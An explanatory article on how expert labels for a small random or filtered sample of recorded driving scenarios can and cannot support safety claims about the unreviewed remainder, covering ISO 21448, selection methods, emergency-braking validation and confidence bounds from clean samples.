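# What expert-labelled driving scenarios can show about the scenarios nobody reviewed

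## Driving scenarios, expert labels and the part nobody reviews

The software in an automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates for part or all of a trip, and its developer has to show that it is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from recorded driving. Sensors on test cars and customers' cars record ordinary traffic, engineers cut the recordings into short pieces, and experts watch some of them and mark the dangerous ones. The pieces that nobody watches usually far outnumber the rest. A safety claim about the whole collection therefore rests on labels for a small part of it, plus some reason to think that we can use those labels to learn about the remainder.

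The same problem comes up with driver assistance. Several of the clearest examples concern automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when a collision looks imminent.

### What counts as a scenario

The unit of all this work is the scenario, a short stretch of driving, recorded or simulated, with its road, road users and events. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), defines a scenario more formally as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, where a scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. The description includes the vehicle's goals, such as staying between the lane markings.

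Engineers use the word "scenario" at several levels of detail. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) sets these out. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a speed of 112 km/h and a gap of 14 metres. A recorded clip is always concrete because the event happened once and in one way. People searching recordings mostly start with a description in words. *RefAV* (2025), a benchmark for such searches, gives the example of a vehicle turning left through the recording car's path in the rain, and compares finding such cases in raw driving logs to looking for a needle in a haystack.

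Recordings have no natural boundaries between scenarios, so somebody has to decide where one stops and the next begins. Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) review the options in *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*. The simplest is to cut the recording into snippets of fixed length. Other methods start a scenario at an event, such as a lane change or a gap to the car ahead that falls below a limit, or let a trained model place the boundaries. Their own method starts a new scenario when the recording vehicle changes its behaviour. If the recording car is following another in its lane, it stays in one scenario however many vehicles overtake it, until another vehicle cuts in and forces it to slow down. Roßberg and colleagues warn that scenarios from different methods may not be comparable.

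The length of a scenario affects the measured hazard rate. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) describes cutting about 10,000 dashcam videos of 40 seconds each into about 53,000 clips of 4 to 6 seconds, 1,000 of which show a collision. If each collision comes from a different video, 10% of the videos contain a collision but only 1.9% of the clips do. A figure like "one hazard per thousand scenarios" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how long a scenario is.

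### Why experts see only a small share

The pool is all the recorded scenarios that somebody wants to make a claim about. Experts have labelled some of them, which form the reviewed set, and the others form the remainder.

Driving datasets are large. *DriveWAM* (2026) reports that the public PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset holds 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, or roughly 1,700 hours. That is modest by a carmaker's standards. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-braking model at the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto that was trained on 10,000 labelled event segments and up to a billion unlabelled windows. Each window is a short history of surrounding road users' positions and movements. A single vehicle can produce terabytes of data per hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026).

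Expert time limits how many clips can be labelled. In *CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026), each 20-second clip took between half an hour and two hours of expert effort, and experts labelled 2,066 clips, about 0.7% of the PhysicalAI dataset. At that pace, the full dataset would take between 95 and 380 working years of 1,600 hours. These labels are unusually detailed, recording what every relevant road user did, when, and because of what. A yes-or-no judgement on whether a clip contains a hazard takes far less time. At one minute per clip, a million clips would take about 16,700 hours, or a little over ten working years. A large company could pay for that once, but probably not for a billion windows, three independent reviewers per clip, or a new round of review each time the question changes.

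The work also yields little, because most driving is uneventful. An expert who watched the raw recordings in order would mostly see routine events, such as cars waiting at traffic lights. *WOD-E2E* (2025) reports that, for a dataset of difficult situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, an automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it covered. Human reviewers then cut this to 0.03% of the original driving.

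### Two kinds of label

An expert who watches a clip can judge whether the situation is hazardous and whether the vehicle behaved unsafely in it. The first judgment is about the world, while the second is about whoever was driving or, if software was driving, about one version of that software.

*nuReasoning* (2026) gives an example of the first kind. A model scored more than 100,000 candidate clips for difficulty, and experts then checked whether the high-scoring ones showed a rare and demanding event, such as an occluded hazard or a complicated negotiation with pedestrians. They confirmed 81.72% of the clips they received. These confirmed labels stay useful when the developer rewrites the driving software, because they describe events on the road that don't depend on the software.

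The Li Auto team produced labels of the second kind. For the first 10 million kilometres, their model ran in "shadow mode", in which it logged each moment when it would have braked but did not apply the brakes. Experts reviewed all of these moments, and justified activations outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1. This is good evidence about that model, but a retrained model will trigger at other moments, which nobody has reviewed. The result also covers only the moments when the model triggered, so it doesn't show how many collisions the model would have failed to brake for.

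Behaviour labels can describe human drivers as well as software. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked annotators whether the driving in a segment was reasonable in its context, and the annotators judged 15.3% of the resulting two-second windows to be failures. Because the drivers were human, these labels do not assess an automated system that might later meet the same traffic.

A scenario's situation label can differ from its behaviour label. A cyclist riding out from behind a parked van is hazardous whoever is driving. If version 1 of the software brakes in time and version 2 notices the cyclist too late, the situation label is the same for both, but the behaviour labels are opposite. A vehicle can also create danger by itself when the situation is almost harmless, such as on an empty motorway on a clear day. ISO describes an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road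 sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes for it.

A little algebra makes the gap precise. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability of failure per scenario as

$$\theta = \int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx$$

where $x$ is a concrete scenario, $I(x)$ is 1 if the vehicle fails in it and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$ is the operational distribution, that is, how often each kind of scenario occurs in the driving the vehicle will actually do. New software changes $I$, and a new city changes $Op$. Now let $h$ be the share of that driving in which the situation is hazardous, $a$ the chance that the vehicle fails in a hazardous situation, and $b$ the chance that it fails in a harmless one. Then

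$$\theta = a\,h + b\,(1-h).$$

Situation labels can at best estimate $h$, and they contain no information about $a$ or $b$. With invented figures of $h$ = 0.001, $a$ = 0.01 and $b$ = 0.0001, about nine failures in ten happen in situations that every expert would correctly call harmless. Behaviour labels have the opposite problem. Version 1 may have a clean record because the roads were quiet or because the software was good, and the record alone can't show which.

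In practice the two questions are hard to keep separate. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, point out that a reviewer may approve of braking for a "ghost object", which the sensors reported but which wasn't there, because the scene looked critical for some unrelated reason. They also find three meanings of "braking was required" in the literature: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was critical enough, or a collision would otherwise have followed. The last is the most objective but also the hardest to judge from a recording, since the driver may have braked and prevented the collision. Judging new software on old clips is difficult for a similar reason, because somebody has to simulate what the new version would have done. In the Li Auto simulations, the other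 road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as built but misread a shadow, or the specification may leave out an uncommon road sign. Its goal is called the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from the vehicle's behaviour, so ISO 21448 is about behaviour, and situations matter as the conditions that trigger it.

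The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. In the draft, ISO (2021) numbered the known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3, with a chapter on evaluating each. A developer can test Area 2 directly, by reproducing the scenarios and fixing what fails. Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so a developer can only argue about how often they will occur and how much harm they will do. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard as requiring a developer's results to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The standard recommends methods that include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period.

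ISO 26262 defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An acceptance criterion is the level that residual risk must stay below to count as reasonable, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, quotes that year's EU rule, under which manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers.

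ISO's example is emergency braking that triggers for no reason and can cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that such braking must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues write the benchmark as $B = M/A$, the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented round numbers of 500 billion kilometres and 250,000 collisions, $B$ is 2 million kilometres. At 50 km/h, a 20-second clip covers about 280 metres, so a million clips cover about 280,000 kilometres. If a system braked for no reason twice as often as the criterion allows, experts who watched the entire pool of clips would most likely not see it happen once.

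In this standard, "unknown" does not mean "unreviewed". The remainder contains many scenarios of familiar kinds that nobody has labelled yet, and the reviewed set can contain an unfamiliar hazard that the experts watched but did not recognise. Some unknown scenarios are in neither set, because no recording car has encountered them yet. Labelling the whole remainder would therefore shrink the unknown area but not eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues observe that a developer can reach 100% coverage on a checklist of scenario types and still not know the residual risk, since coverage measures which kinds of scenario the tests have exercised and has no fixed relation to how often the vehicle will fail.

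### A million clips, 3,000 reviews

The rest of the argument uses one example. A developer has a pool of 1,000,000 recorded clips of 20 seconds each, about 5,600 hours of driving. Experts look for one hazard, which the developer has defined beforehand as a situation that could lead to a collision. Their labels describe the recorded situations and don't evaluate any software version. The developer draws 3,000 clips at random for review, giving every clip the same 0.3% chance of selection. The experts find no hazard in them. The other 997,000 clips are the remainder.

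The random draw makes this a friendlier case than most real ones, where a filter decides what the experts see. The quantity of interest is the hazard rate of the remainder, meaning the share of its scenarios that truly contain the hazard:

$$h_R = \frac{1}{997{,}000}\sum_{i \in R} y_i$$

with $R$ the remainder and $y_i$ equal to 1 if clip $i$ contains the hazard and 0 if it does not. The experts have observed none of the $y_i$ in this sum. Strictly speaking they have not observed those of the 3,000 either, only their own judgements of them. Two numbers describe how good such judgements are. Sensitivity is the share of true hazards that reviewers label as hazards, and specificity is the share of harmless scenarios that they label as harmless. With a sensitivity of 80%, a hazard among the 3,000 has one chance in five of slipping through. The absence of any alarm is itself a little informative.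 At a specificity of 99%, harmless clips alone would have set off about 30 false alarms, so these reviewers are either very accurate or very reluctant to mark anything, and the second would be bad news for their sensitivity.

The developer wants to use the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable. The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving also calls for a safety case. The developer could claim that the other 997,000 clips are also free of the hazard or, more cautiously, put an upper limit on $h_R$. Either claim goes beyond the clips that people have reviewed, so it needs a premise connecting those clips to the unreviewed ones.

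The most obvious basis for drawing conclusions about unreviewed clips from labelled ones is that they resemble each other. Neurohr and colleagues note that scenario-based testing often assumes smoothness, meaning that a small change in a scenario makes only a small change in whatever is being measured. This assumption lets testers extend a result from one scenario to similar ones. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that it holds for machine-learned perception, where minor changes to the input can flip the output. It isn't obviously true of driving situations either, since two clips of the same street can match in nearly every respect except that in one of them a child is standing between the parked cars. Some developers might prefer to train a classifier to tell reviewed clips from unreviewed ones, and be reassured if it fails. Others would rely on the clips having been drawn at random for review,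 without appealing to resemblance. These arguments rest on different premises and support different conclusions.

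## How scenarios are chosen for expert review

A developer looking for hazards would probably not pick 3,000 clips out of a million at random. Most developers use a rule, a score or a model to choose clips that look dangerous for the experts to review. The selection method determines what the labels can prove about the unreviewed clips through each clip's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being selected for review.

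The inclusion probability of scenario $i$, written $\pi_i$, is the chance, fixed before review, that the selection procedure picks it for labelling. In the running example it is 0.3% for every clip. The probabilities don't have to be equal, but none can be zero if the labels are to support an estimate for the whole pool without further assumptions. A hazard in a clip that the procedure could never pick cannot affect the estimate, however many clips the experts watch. The developer must also know the probability for each reviewed clip, because weighting needs it to correct for the over-representation of clips that the procedure favours.

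| Method | Good for | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | Estimating a rate | Known and equal |
| Random draw within categories | Estimating a rate while seeing more of the rare categories | Known, and non-zero if every category gets a share |
| Review of trigger events | Finding abrupt events cheaply | 1 with a trigger, 0 without |
| Ranking by risk score | Filling a fixed budget with suspicious clips | 1 above the cut-off, 0 below |
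| Active learning | Training a model with few labels | Usually unknown beforehand, often zero |
| Experts' own choice | Hazards that no rule describes | Unknown |

### Random draws

In a uniform draw, a random number generator picks the scenarios. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) drew 5,000 scenarios this way from each of three public datasets, though for analysis by software rather than experts. It fixed the generator's starting value, which lets others repeat the draw and check that nobody has swapped any scenarios.

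An older example comes from SHRP 2, an American study that put instruments in cars and recorded 34.5 million miles of everyday driving. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) lists about 32,000 randomly sampled stretches of routine driving from the study, which people checked on video and labelled by hand. The sample covers only driving above 5 mph. A car backing slowly out of a parking space could not be selected, so even a random sample supports claims only about the recordings it was drawn from.

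However, a random draw finds few hazards. If 100 of the million clips are hazardous, 3,000 random clips will contain an average of 0.3 hazardous clips, and there is a 74% chance that they contain none. *Safety-aware Active Learning with Perceptual Ambiguity and Severity Assessment* (Rajendran, Ollier and colleagues, 2022) describes random sampling as usually just a baseline, because it has no intelligent strategy. That is fair if the aim is to train a model. But the lack of a strategy makes random sampling suitable for estimating a rate, because nobody's idea of what danger looks like affects which clips the experts see.

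A developer can improve on a uniform draw by sorting the pool into categories and drawing at random within each. Suppose that 50,000 of the million clips show pedestrians at junctions. A uniform draw of 3,000 would include about 150 of these. If the developer instead draws 1,500 from this category and 1,500 from everything else, experts see ten times as many of these clips. Every clip still has a known, nonzero probability of inclusion, which is 3% in the pedestrian category and about 0.16% elsewhere. *DriveWAM* chooses training data in a similar way, taking the clips that scored high for rare or dangerous events and a uniform 50% sample of the rest.

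This design can still give an unreliable estimate if the sample from the ordinary category is small. In the junction example, each reviewed background clip represents about 633 clips, so a hazard in one of them would move the estimate nineteen times as far as a hazard at a junction. *TriDrive* (2026), on a system for forecasting and driver monitoring, reports this problem in a human evaluation of 33 weighted events. A few background events had much of the weight, so the uncertainty was large. In a separate evaluation of 20 events, the interval for the share of events that one system detected ran from 2% to 54%. The selection probabilities were sound, but there were too few events for a useful estimate.

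### Triggers and risk scores

A trigger is a fixed rule applied to the recorded signals, such as "braking harder than 3 m/s²". It takes almost no computation to run on every clip. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) started with 5,781 moments when a driver took over from the automation, and selected a takeover for manual review if any of several indicators crossed its threshold. One indicator was braking harder than 5 m/s² within three seconds. Another was a time to collision (how long two road users would take to meet if they carried on as they are) below two seconds. People labelled 749 cases. The remaining takeovers had no chance of review, and the triggers may have missed some dangerous ones because the signals had gaps. Only 3,662 takeovers had a valid time to collision, so this indicator could not select any of the other 2,119, however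 close the car ahead was.

Many triggers also depend on what the recording vehicle did. *nuReasoning* kept a clip only if something unusual made the vehicle change its behaviour, for example by braking, yielding or changing lane. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also kept only interactions in which other vehicles measurably influenced the recording vehicle. This is a sensible way to discard harmless oddities. But if a child steps off the kerb and back again and the driver never notices, the vehicle doesn't brake or swerve, and its motion signals look like calm driving.

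Instead of applying the yes-or-no rule, a risk score ranks scenarios, and experts work down the list until the budget runs out. Navarro and colleagues describe how their software computes such a score. For each road user and each pair of road users, it calculates quantities such as speed, acceleration, time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash, caps each one at a threshold, and adds them up with weights. The score for the whole scene is the sum over road users divided by the number of road users scored, so one near-collision counts for less in a scene with fifty road users than in a scene with five. Extra weight for pedestrians, cyclists and road users near the recording car partly offsets this. The software can also replay a scene with one road user continuing at constant velocity, which helps to find situations that ended well only because somebody reacted.

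Any cut-off on a score used to select scenarios also determines which ones nobody reviews. Huang and colleagues combined 20 datasets and, as a first filter, kept the 10% of frames with the highest risk in each source. Further thresholds reduced these to 31,398 events. Because the first filter always keeps 10% of frames, the number that pass it doesn't show how dangerous the driving was. For *nuReasoning*, experts received only clips that the scoring model gave at least 5 out of 10. They confirmed 81.72% of these, but that figure doesn't show how many demanding clips scored below 5.

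The share of driving data that such a search finds is easily mistaken for the natural frequency of rare events. For Waymo, 0.03% is the share that its automated search caught and human reviewers then confirmed. *WOD-E2E* describes its rare scenarios as occurring with a frequency of less than 0.03%, and *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of all the driving data. Counting any rare events that the search missed would raise the figure, so it is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

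The only way to find out what a filter misses is to look at what it rejected. For *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset for testing searches for rare objects, people inspected every image, including those an automatic filter might have discarded as irrelevant. This took eight months. Each image was reviewed at least twice and took more than a minute on average. Reviewing a random sample of what a filter rejected would also show what it misses, with less certainty but a small fraction of the work.

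### Active learning and experts' own choice

In active learning, a model helps choose its own training examples. Engineers train it on a few labelled clips, use it to classify the rest, and send the most informative clip to an expert. They add the new label, retrain the model and repeat until the budget runs out. Rajendran and colleagues distinguish uncertainty sampling, which picks cases near the model's decision boundary, from diversity sampling, which picks cases unlike those it was trained on. They also mention work that trains a classifier to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones.

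Jarl, Rahrovani and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, tested two measures of uncertainty on recordings from Volvo Cars. The margin is the gap between the model's two most probable classes, and the procedure picks the clip with the smallest gap. If a model gives a manoeuvre a 48% chance of being a cut-in and a 45% chance of being a car passing on the left, the margin is 3 percentage points and the clip is a strong candidate for review. Entropy uses the probabilities $p_c$ of all classes,

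$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

and the procedure picks the clip with the highest value.

Jarl and colleagues started with 10 labelled trajectories and an unlabelled set of about 1,600 to 2,200, in which cars passed on the left, passed on the right, or cut in. With a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, selecting trajectories by either measure mostly beat random selection when cut-ins made up 33% or 10% of the data. The benefit depended on how the team converted the trajectories into numbers, and with a neural network there was no significant difference between the strategies. Results were worst when cut-ins fell to 5%. In another test, the classifier was trained only on the two kinds of passing, so cut-ins were an unknown class. Uncertainty sampling then found more cut-ins than random selection with the support vector machine, but again did about as well as random selection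 with the neural network.

This is encouraging for building a catalogue of manoeuvres, but it is weaker evidence for safety review, where the hazard might appear in one clip in a thousand or fewer, far below the 5% at which the method was already struggling. A more basic problem, which Rajendran and colleagues point out, is that a model can be confidently wrong, and measures of uncertainty cannot detect such errors. If a model labels a dark shape by the road as a shadow with high confidence, uncertainty sampling will not prioritise that clip for expert review. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) has people label only the most informative samples and uses the model to label others, so a confident mistake could enter the training data as if it were correct.

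Rajendran and colleagues propose that annotators also rate how ambiguous an image is and how critical a mistake would be. Their criticality score multiplies the severity of a misclassification by a sum over visible factors that make it more likely, such as bad weather or an obstructed camera. This would shift attention towards serious errors, but it would not produce usable inclusion probabilities. Each selection depends on the model, which in turn depends on all the earlier labels, and a clip with a confident, low-risk prediction may have no chance of being selected. A developer can fix this by choosing some of the clips for review at random.

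Experts can also choose scenarios by hand. *WOD-E2E* has a "Spotlight" category for challenging scenarios that people selected this way, alongside categories defined by rules. An engineer who remembers an odd incident, or has a hunch about low sun at a particular junction, may find a hazard that nobody has written a rule for. But nobody knows how likely the engineer was to choose a different clip, so these selections can't support an estimate about the scenarios nobody reviewed. They belong in the catalogue of known hazards, where one good example is useful regardless of how it was chosen.

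### NVIDIA's Halos pipeline

Industrial practice combines several of these methods. One documented example is the 2026 *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, from NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated vehicles. In it, Topan, Anand and colleagues start with a numerical safety requirement. In one of their examples, an advanced driver-assistance system at junctions may cause at most one conflict that is not generally controllable per 20,000 hours of operation. They calculate that showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times as much driving, or 60,000 hours, without an error.

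The data must follow "the expected customer distribution", meaning the mix of roads and conditions in which customers will drive. Topan and colleagues give the example of a dataset with too many motorway miles, which cannot support a claim about urban junctions. Engineers then reduce the 60,000 hours to the parts relevant to the requirement, in this case the junctions. Dropping the other clips sets their inclusion probability to zero, which is legitimate because the claim doesn't cover them. This step assumes that the automatic labels find all the junctions.

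Next, a simulator runs the driving software on the selected recordings, and programs called analysers search the results for failures. An analyser's recall is the share of true failures that it flags, the same quantity as a reviewer's sensitivity. Its precision is the share of its flags that are true failures. NVIDIA tunes its analysers for high recall, even though this lowers precision, because a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. People then review the flagged events and remove the harmless ones, and the reported failure rate is based on the failures that remain. After launch, data from customers' cars show whether the assumptions about how customers drive were right.

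The order of these steps makes sense, but the human review removes only false alarms. Reviewers never see the failures that the analyser missed, so the number of missed failures has to be estimated from the analyser's recall. If reviewers confirm 9 failures, the best estimate of the total is 10 if recall is 90%, but 30 if recall is 30%. Topan and colleagues require developers to take the precision and recall of their tools into account, but measuring recall requires some true failures found without the analyser's help, for instance in a random sample of unflagged driving.

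*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes an algorithm, tuned for very high recall, that passes candidate events to human reviewers. If there are too many candidates, reviewers can take a random sample, preferably within categories. This method is sound for the candidates, but it provides no labels for the driving that produced none. For that driving, the paper assumes "for simplicity" that recall is perfect, meaning that the algorithm missed no events.

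### Emergency braking as the hard case

The Li Auto study of emergency braking is a hard case because its review was so thorough. People reviewed every trigger event from the 10 million kilometres in shadow mode, so there was no sampling error, and a team of experts independently checked each event again. Wang and colleagues report more than 100 justified activations for every unjustified one, which means that over 99% were justified.

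Let $TP$ be the number of correct activations, $FP$ the number of false ones, and $FN$ the number of moments when the model should have braked but didn't. Then

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{TP}{FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The ratio of correct to false activations does not include the missed moments, $FN$. Suppose a model activated correctly 1,000 times and falsely 10 times. Its recall would be 95% if it missed 50 hazards and 20% if it missed 4,000, but in both cases the ratio would be 100 to 1 and the reviewers would have watched the same events. A developer could even improve the ratio by making the model brake only in the most blatant cases, although it would then miss more of the other hazards.

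Every trigger event was selected for review (inclusion probability 1), and no other moment was (inclusion probability 0). The labels can therefore show how many activations were justified, but not how many hazards the model missed, because every missed hazard lies in the moments that were never selected.

Even for false alarms, the ratio is not enough on its own, because the acceptance criterion limits events per kilometre. Under the earlier invented benchmark of one event per 2 million kilometres, a system may brake falsely five times in 10 million kilometres. At exactly 100 correct activations to each false one, a system with 505 activations over that distance would have five false ones and just pass, while a system with 5,050 would have 50, ten times the limit.

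Wang and colleagues provide other evidence about missed hazards from 2,000 accident scenarios replayed in simulation. They gave full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for a collision at lower speed. The model scored 67.8 out of 100, against 47.5 for the older rule-based system. The improvement is large, but the score also shows that many of these collisions still happened. People picked the scenarios by hand to cover different manoeuvres, so the score does not give a collision rate on the road.

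They also measured distance driven per accident over more than a billion kilometres with the brakes active. It was 35% higher than with the rule-based system alone, which means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. This measure does count a missed hazard if it led to a collision that a driver reported or the car's impact sensors registered. None of these figures include misses where the driver braked in time.

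### SCOUT and labels passed from model to model

Some developers reduce expert review by training a model to imitate the reviewers. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) did this with 90,000 driving scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro. The labels recorded which of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, appeared in each scene. A random 10,000 scenes received initial labels. The team trained a large vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on 8,000 of them and used it to label the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, on the large model's labels. SCOUT uses data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed.

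Yildiz and colleagues report that annotating a scene takes a person 10 to 15 minutes, the large model 69 seconds and SCOUT 7 seconds. Labelling all 90,000 scenes would therefore take at least 15,000 hours of human work, or about 180 hours of computing with SCOUT. Each faster method is also less accurate. On the 2,000 test scenes, the large model's average recall was 82% and SCOUT's was 79%, so SCOUT missed about one conflict label in five.

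Those percentages measure agreement with the initial labels, which are a weakness of the experiment. The plan was for people to label the scenes, but the experiment used a mostly automated annotator designed by experts, and the team treated its output as human ground truth. If this annotator systematically overlooked a conflict, the other two models would be marked correct for overlooking it too.

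The random draw of 10,000 is a strong part of the design within the 90,000 scenes, because each scene had a one in nine chance of being included. But the 90,000 scenes were not a random sample of driving. In the pipeline that Yildiz and colleagues describe, software cuts a scene out of the raw footage only if other sensor data, such as deceleration or distance to a collision, indicate an interesting event. The rest of the footage had no chance of being labelled, so the random draw can show only what the software selected.

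### What the 15.3% in DriveJudge measures

For DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues scored the human driving in more than 300,000 clips using fixed rules on matters such as lane keeping, progress, comfort and distance to other vehicles, then searched for segments with low scores. Annotators judged 10,732 of these segments, which yielded 33,577 two-second windows, and rated 15.3% of the windows as failures. Because the segments were selected for low scores, this percentage is not a failure rate for human driving in general. The selection suits the aim of collecting cases in which the rules and human judgement might disagree, such as when a driver leaves the lane to get around roadworks.

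It would be wrong to conclude that people drive badly 15.3% of the time. Let $s$ be the share of driving with low scores, $f_1$ the failure rate within it, and $f_0$ the failure rate in all other driving. The overall rate is

$$f = s f_1 + (1-s) f_0.$$

The labels give $f_1$ = 15.3%. As a rough illustration, suppose each segment came from a different clip and these were all the low-scoring clips, so that $s$ is about 3.5%. The overall failure rate would then be 0.5% if the other clips had no failures ($f_0$ = 0), 1.5% if $f_0$ were 1%, and 5.4% if $f_0$ were 5%. The labels do not help to choose between these values, because nobody labelled any of the 96.5% of the driving to which $f_0$ applies.

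The results give some reason to doubt that high-scoring driving is good driving, and therefore that $f_0$ is close to zero. On the test set, the rule-based score separated reasonable driving from failures with an AUC of 57.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This test used only clips that the search had already selected, and the score may do better across all driving. Still, a result this close to chance makes a high score weak evidence that a clip contains no failure. The failure rate was also 23.3% in the test set, against 15.3% in the dataset as a whole, so it changes with the selection even within one dataset.

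### Finding hazards and counting them

Selecting clips to find hazards conflicts with selecting them to estimate how many hazards there are. Ranking clips by risk is much better than random selection for improving the vehicle, because it finds more hazards for engineers to study, reproduce and fix. Suppose that the pool of a million clips contains 100 hazards and that a good risk score places 60 of them in its top 3,000. Experts who review those 3,000 clips will find 60 hazards, while experts who review 3,000 random clips will most likely find none.

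If the pool instead contains 5,000 hazards and the score again places 60 of them in the top 3,000, the experts see the same result, but 4,940 hazards go unreviewed instead of 40. The experts could tell these pools apart using the random draw, which would contain about 15 hazards in the second case. With ranked review, they would need separate evidence about how many hazards the score misses.

A skewed selection can also degrade a model trained on it. In Li Auto's labelled training data, 20% of the windows called for braking, while the fleet's driving was mostly uneventful. In safe but misleading scenes, a model trained only on those labels braked unnecessarily more often or harder than the rule-based system, and scored 92.7 for comfort against the rule-based system's 96.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the high proportion of events in the labelled data.

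A developer can split the review budget between high-risk clips and random ones. SHRP 2 includes both confirmed safety-critical events and randomly sampled routine driving. In the running example, experts could review the 2,000 clips with the highest risk scores and 1,000 random clips from the other 998,000. Every clip would then have a known, non-zero probability of being reviewed, either 100% or about 0.1%. The experts would probably find dozens of hazards, but the claim about the unreviewed clips would be weaker because it would rest on 1,000 random reviews instead of 3,000. The developer in the example used the whole budget on random clips, which gave the strongest basis for a claim about the other 997,000 but left the engineers with no hazards to study.

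## What a random sample proves about the unreviewed scenarios

The developer in the running example spent the whole review budget on 3,000 randomly drawn clips, and the experts found no hazard in them. Suppose for now that the experts never miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. Even then, the sample supports some claims about the 997,000 unreviewed clips much better than others.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

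The developer might want to make any of these claims:

- No hazard remains among the unreviewed clips.
- At most *k* hazards remain among them.
- The hazard rate among them is below *r*.
- The hazard rate in future driving is below *r*.

A sample cannot prove that no hazard remains. If the pool contains a single hazardous clip, a random draw of 3,000 has a 99.7% chance of missing it, and experts would have to review 950,000 clips for a 95% chance of seeing it. To rule out a hazard, the developer needs either labels for the whole pool or a reason independent of the sample, such as the absence of trams in the city where the car will drive.

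A limit on the number of remaining hazards is also a limit on their rate. For example, 500 hazards in 997,000 clips is a rate of 0.05%. Either limit requires a random sample in which each clip's chance of inclusion is known and every sampled clip is labelled. "Below 0.1%" sounds more reassuring than "up to 1,000 hazards", although the two limits are nearly the same for this many clips.

The claim about future driving requires all of this and a reason to think the pool resembles the driving the vehicle will do. Reviewing more clips cannot provide that reason. For example, if all the clips come from one city in summer, experts could label every clip and still learn nothing about driving in snow.

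### The bound from a clean sample

Suppose that a share $r$ of the pool is hazardous. A randomly drawn clip is then harmless with probability $1-r$, and $n$ independent draws are all harmless with probability $(1-r)^n$. The higher the rate, the luckier a clean sample would have to be. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

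The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small. For 3,000 clean clips, the bound is 0.0998%, or 998 hazards in a million clips. All 998 would be among the unreviewed clips, because the experts saw none of them.

The largest number of hazards that a clean sample leaves plausible is roughly 998, but the true number could be zero, so the developer should not expect about 1,000. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated samples. It is not the probability that this pool's rate is below the bound.

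If the experts find hazards, the same reasoning gives a higher bound. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study how to check what a search or filter has missed. For $k$ findings in $n$ draws, their upper bound is the highest rate at which $k$ or fewer findings would have a probability of at least 5%. Finding one hazard among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and finding two would raise it to 0.21%.

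The bound applies to the pool as a whole, not to each kind of scenario in it. If 900 of the million clips show a car driving the wrong way on a motorway, all 900 could be hazardous without contradicting the result. The sample would contain 2.7 such clips on average and would have a 7% chance of containing none.

A clean sample is also weak evidence when the target is much stricter than the bound. Suppose the developer must show a rate below one hazard in 10,000 clips. If a pool is at that limit, 74% of random samples of 3,000 clips would be clean, so a clean result does little to distinguish pools that meet the target from pools that don't.

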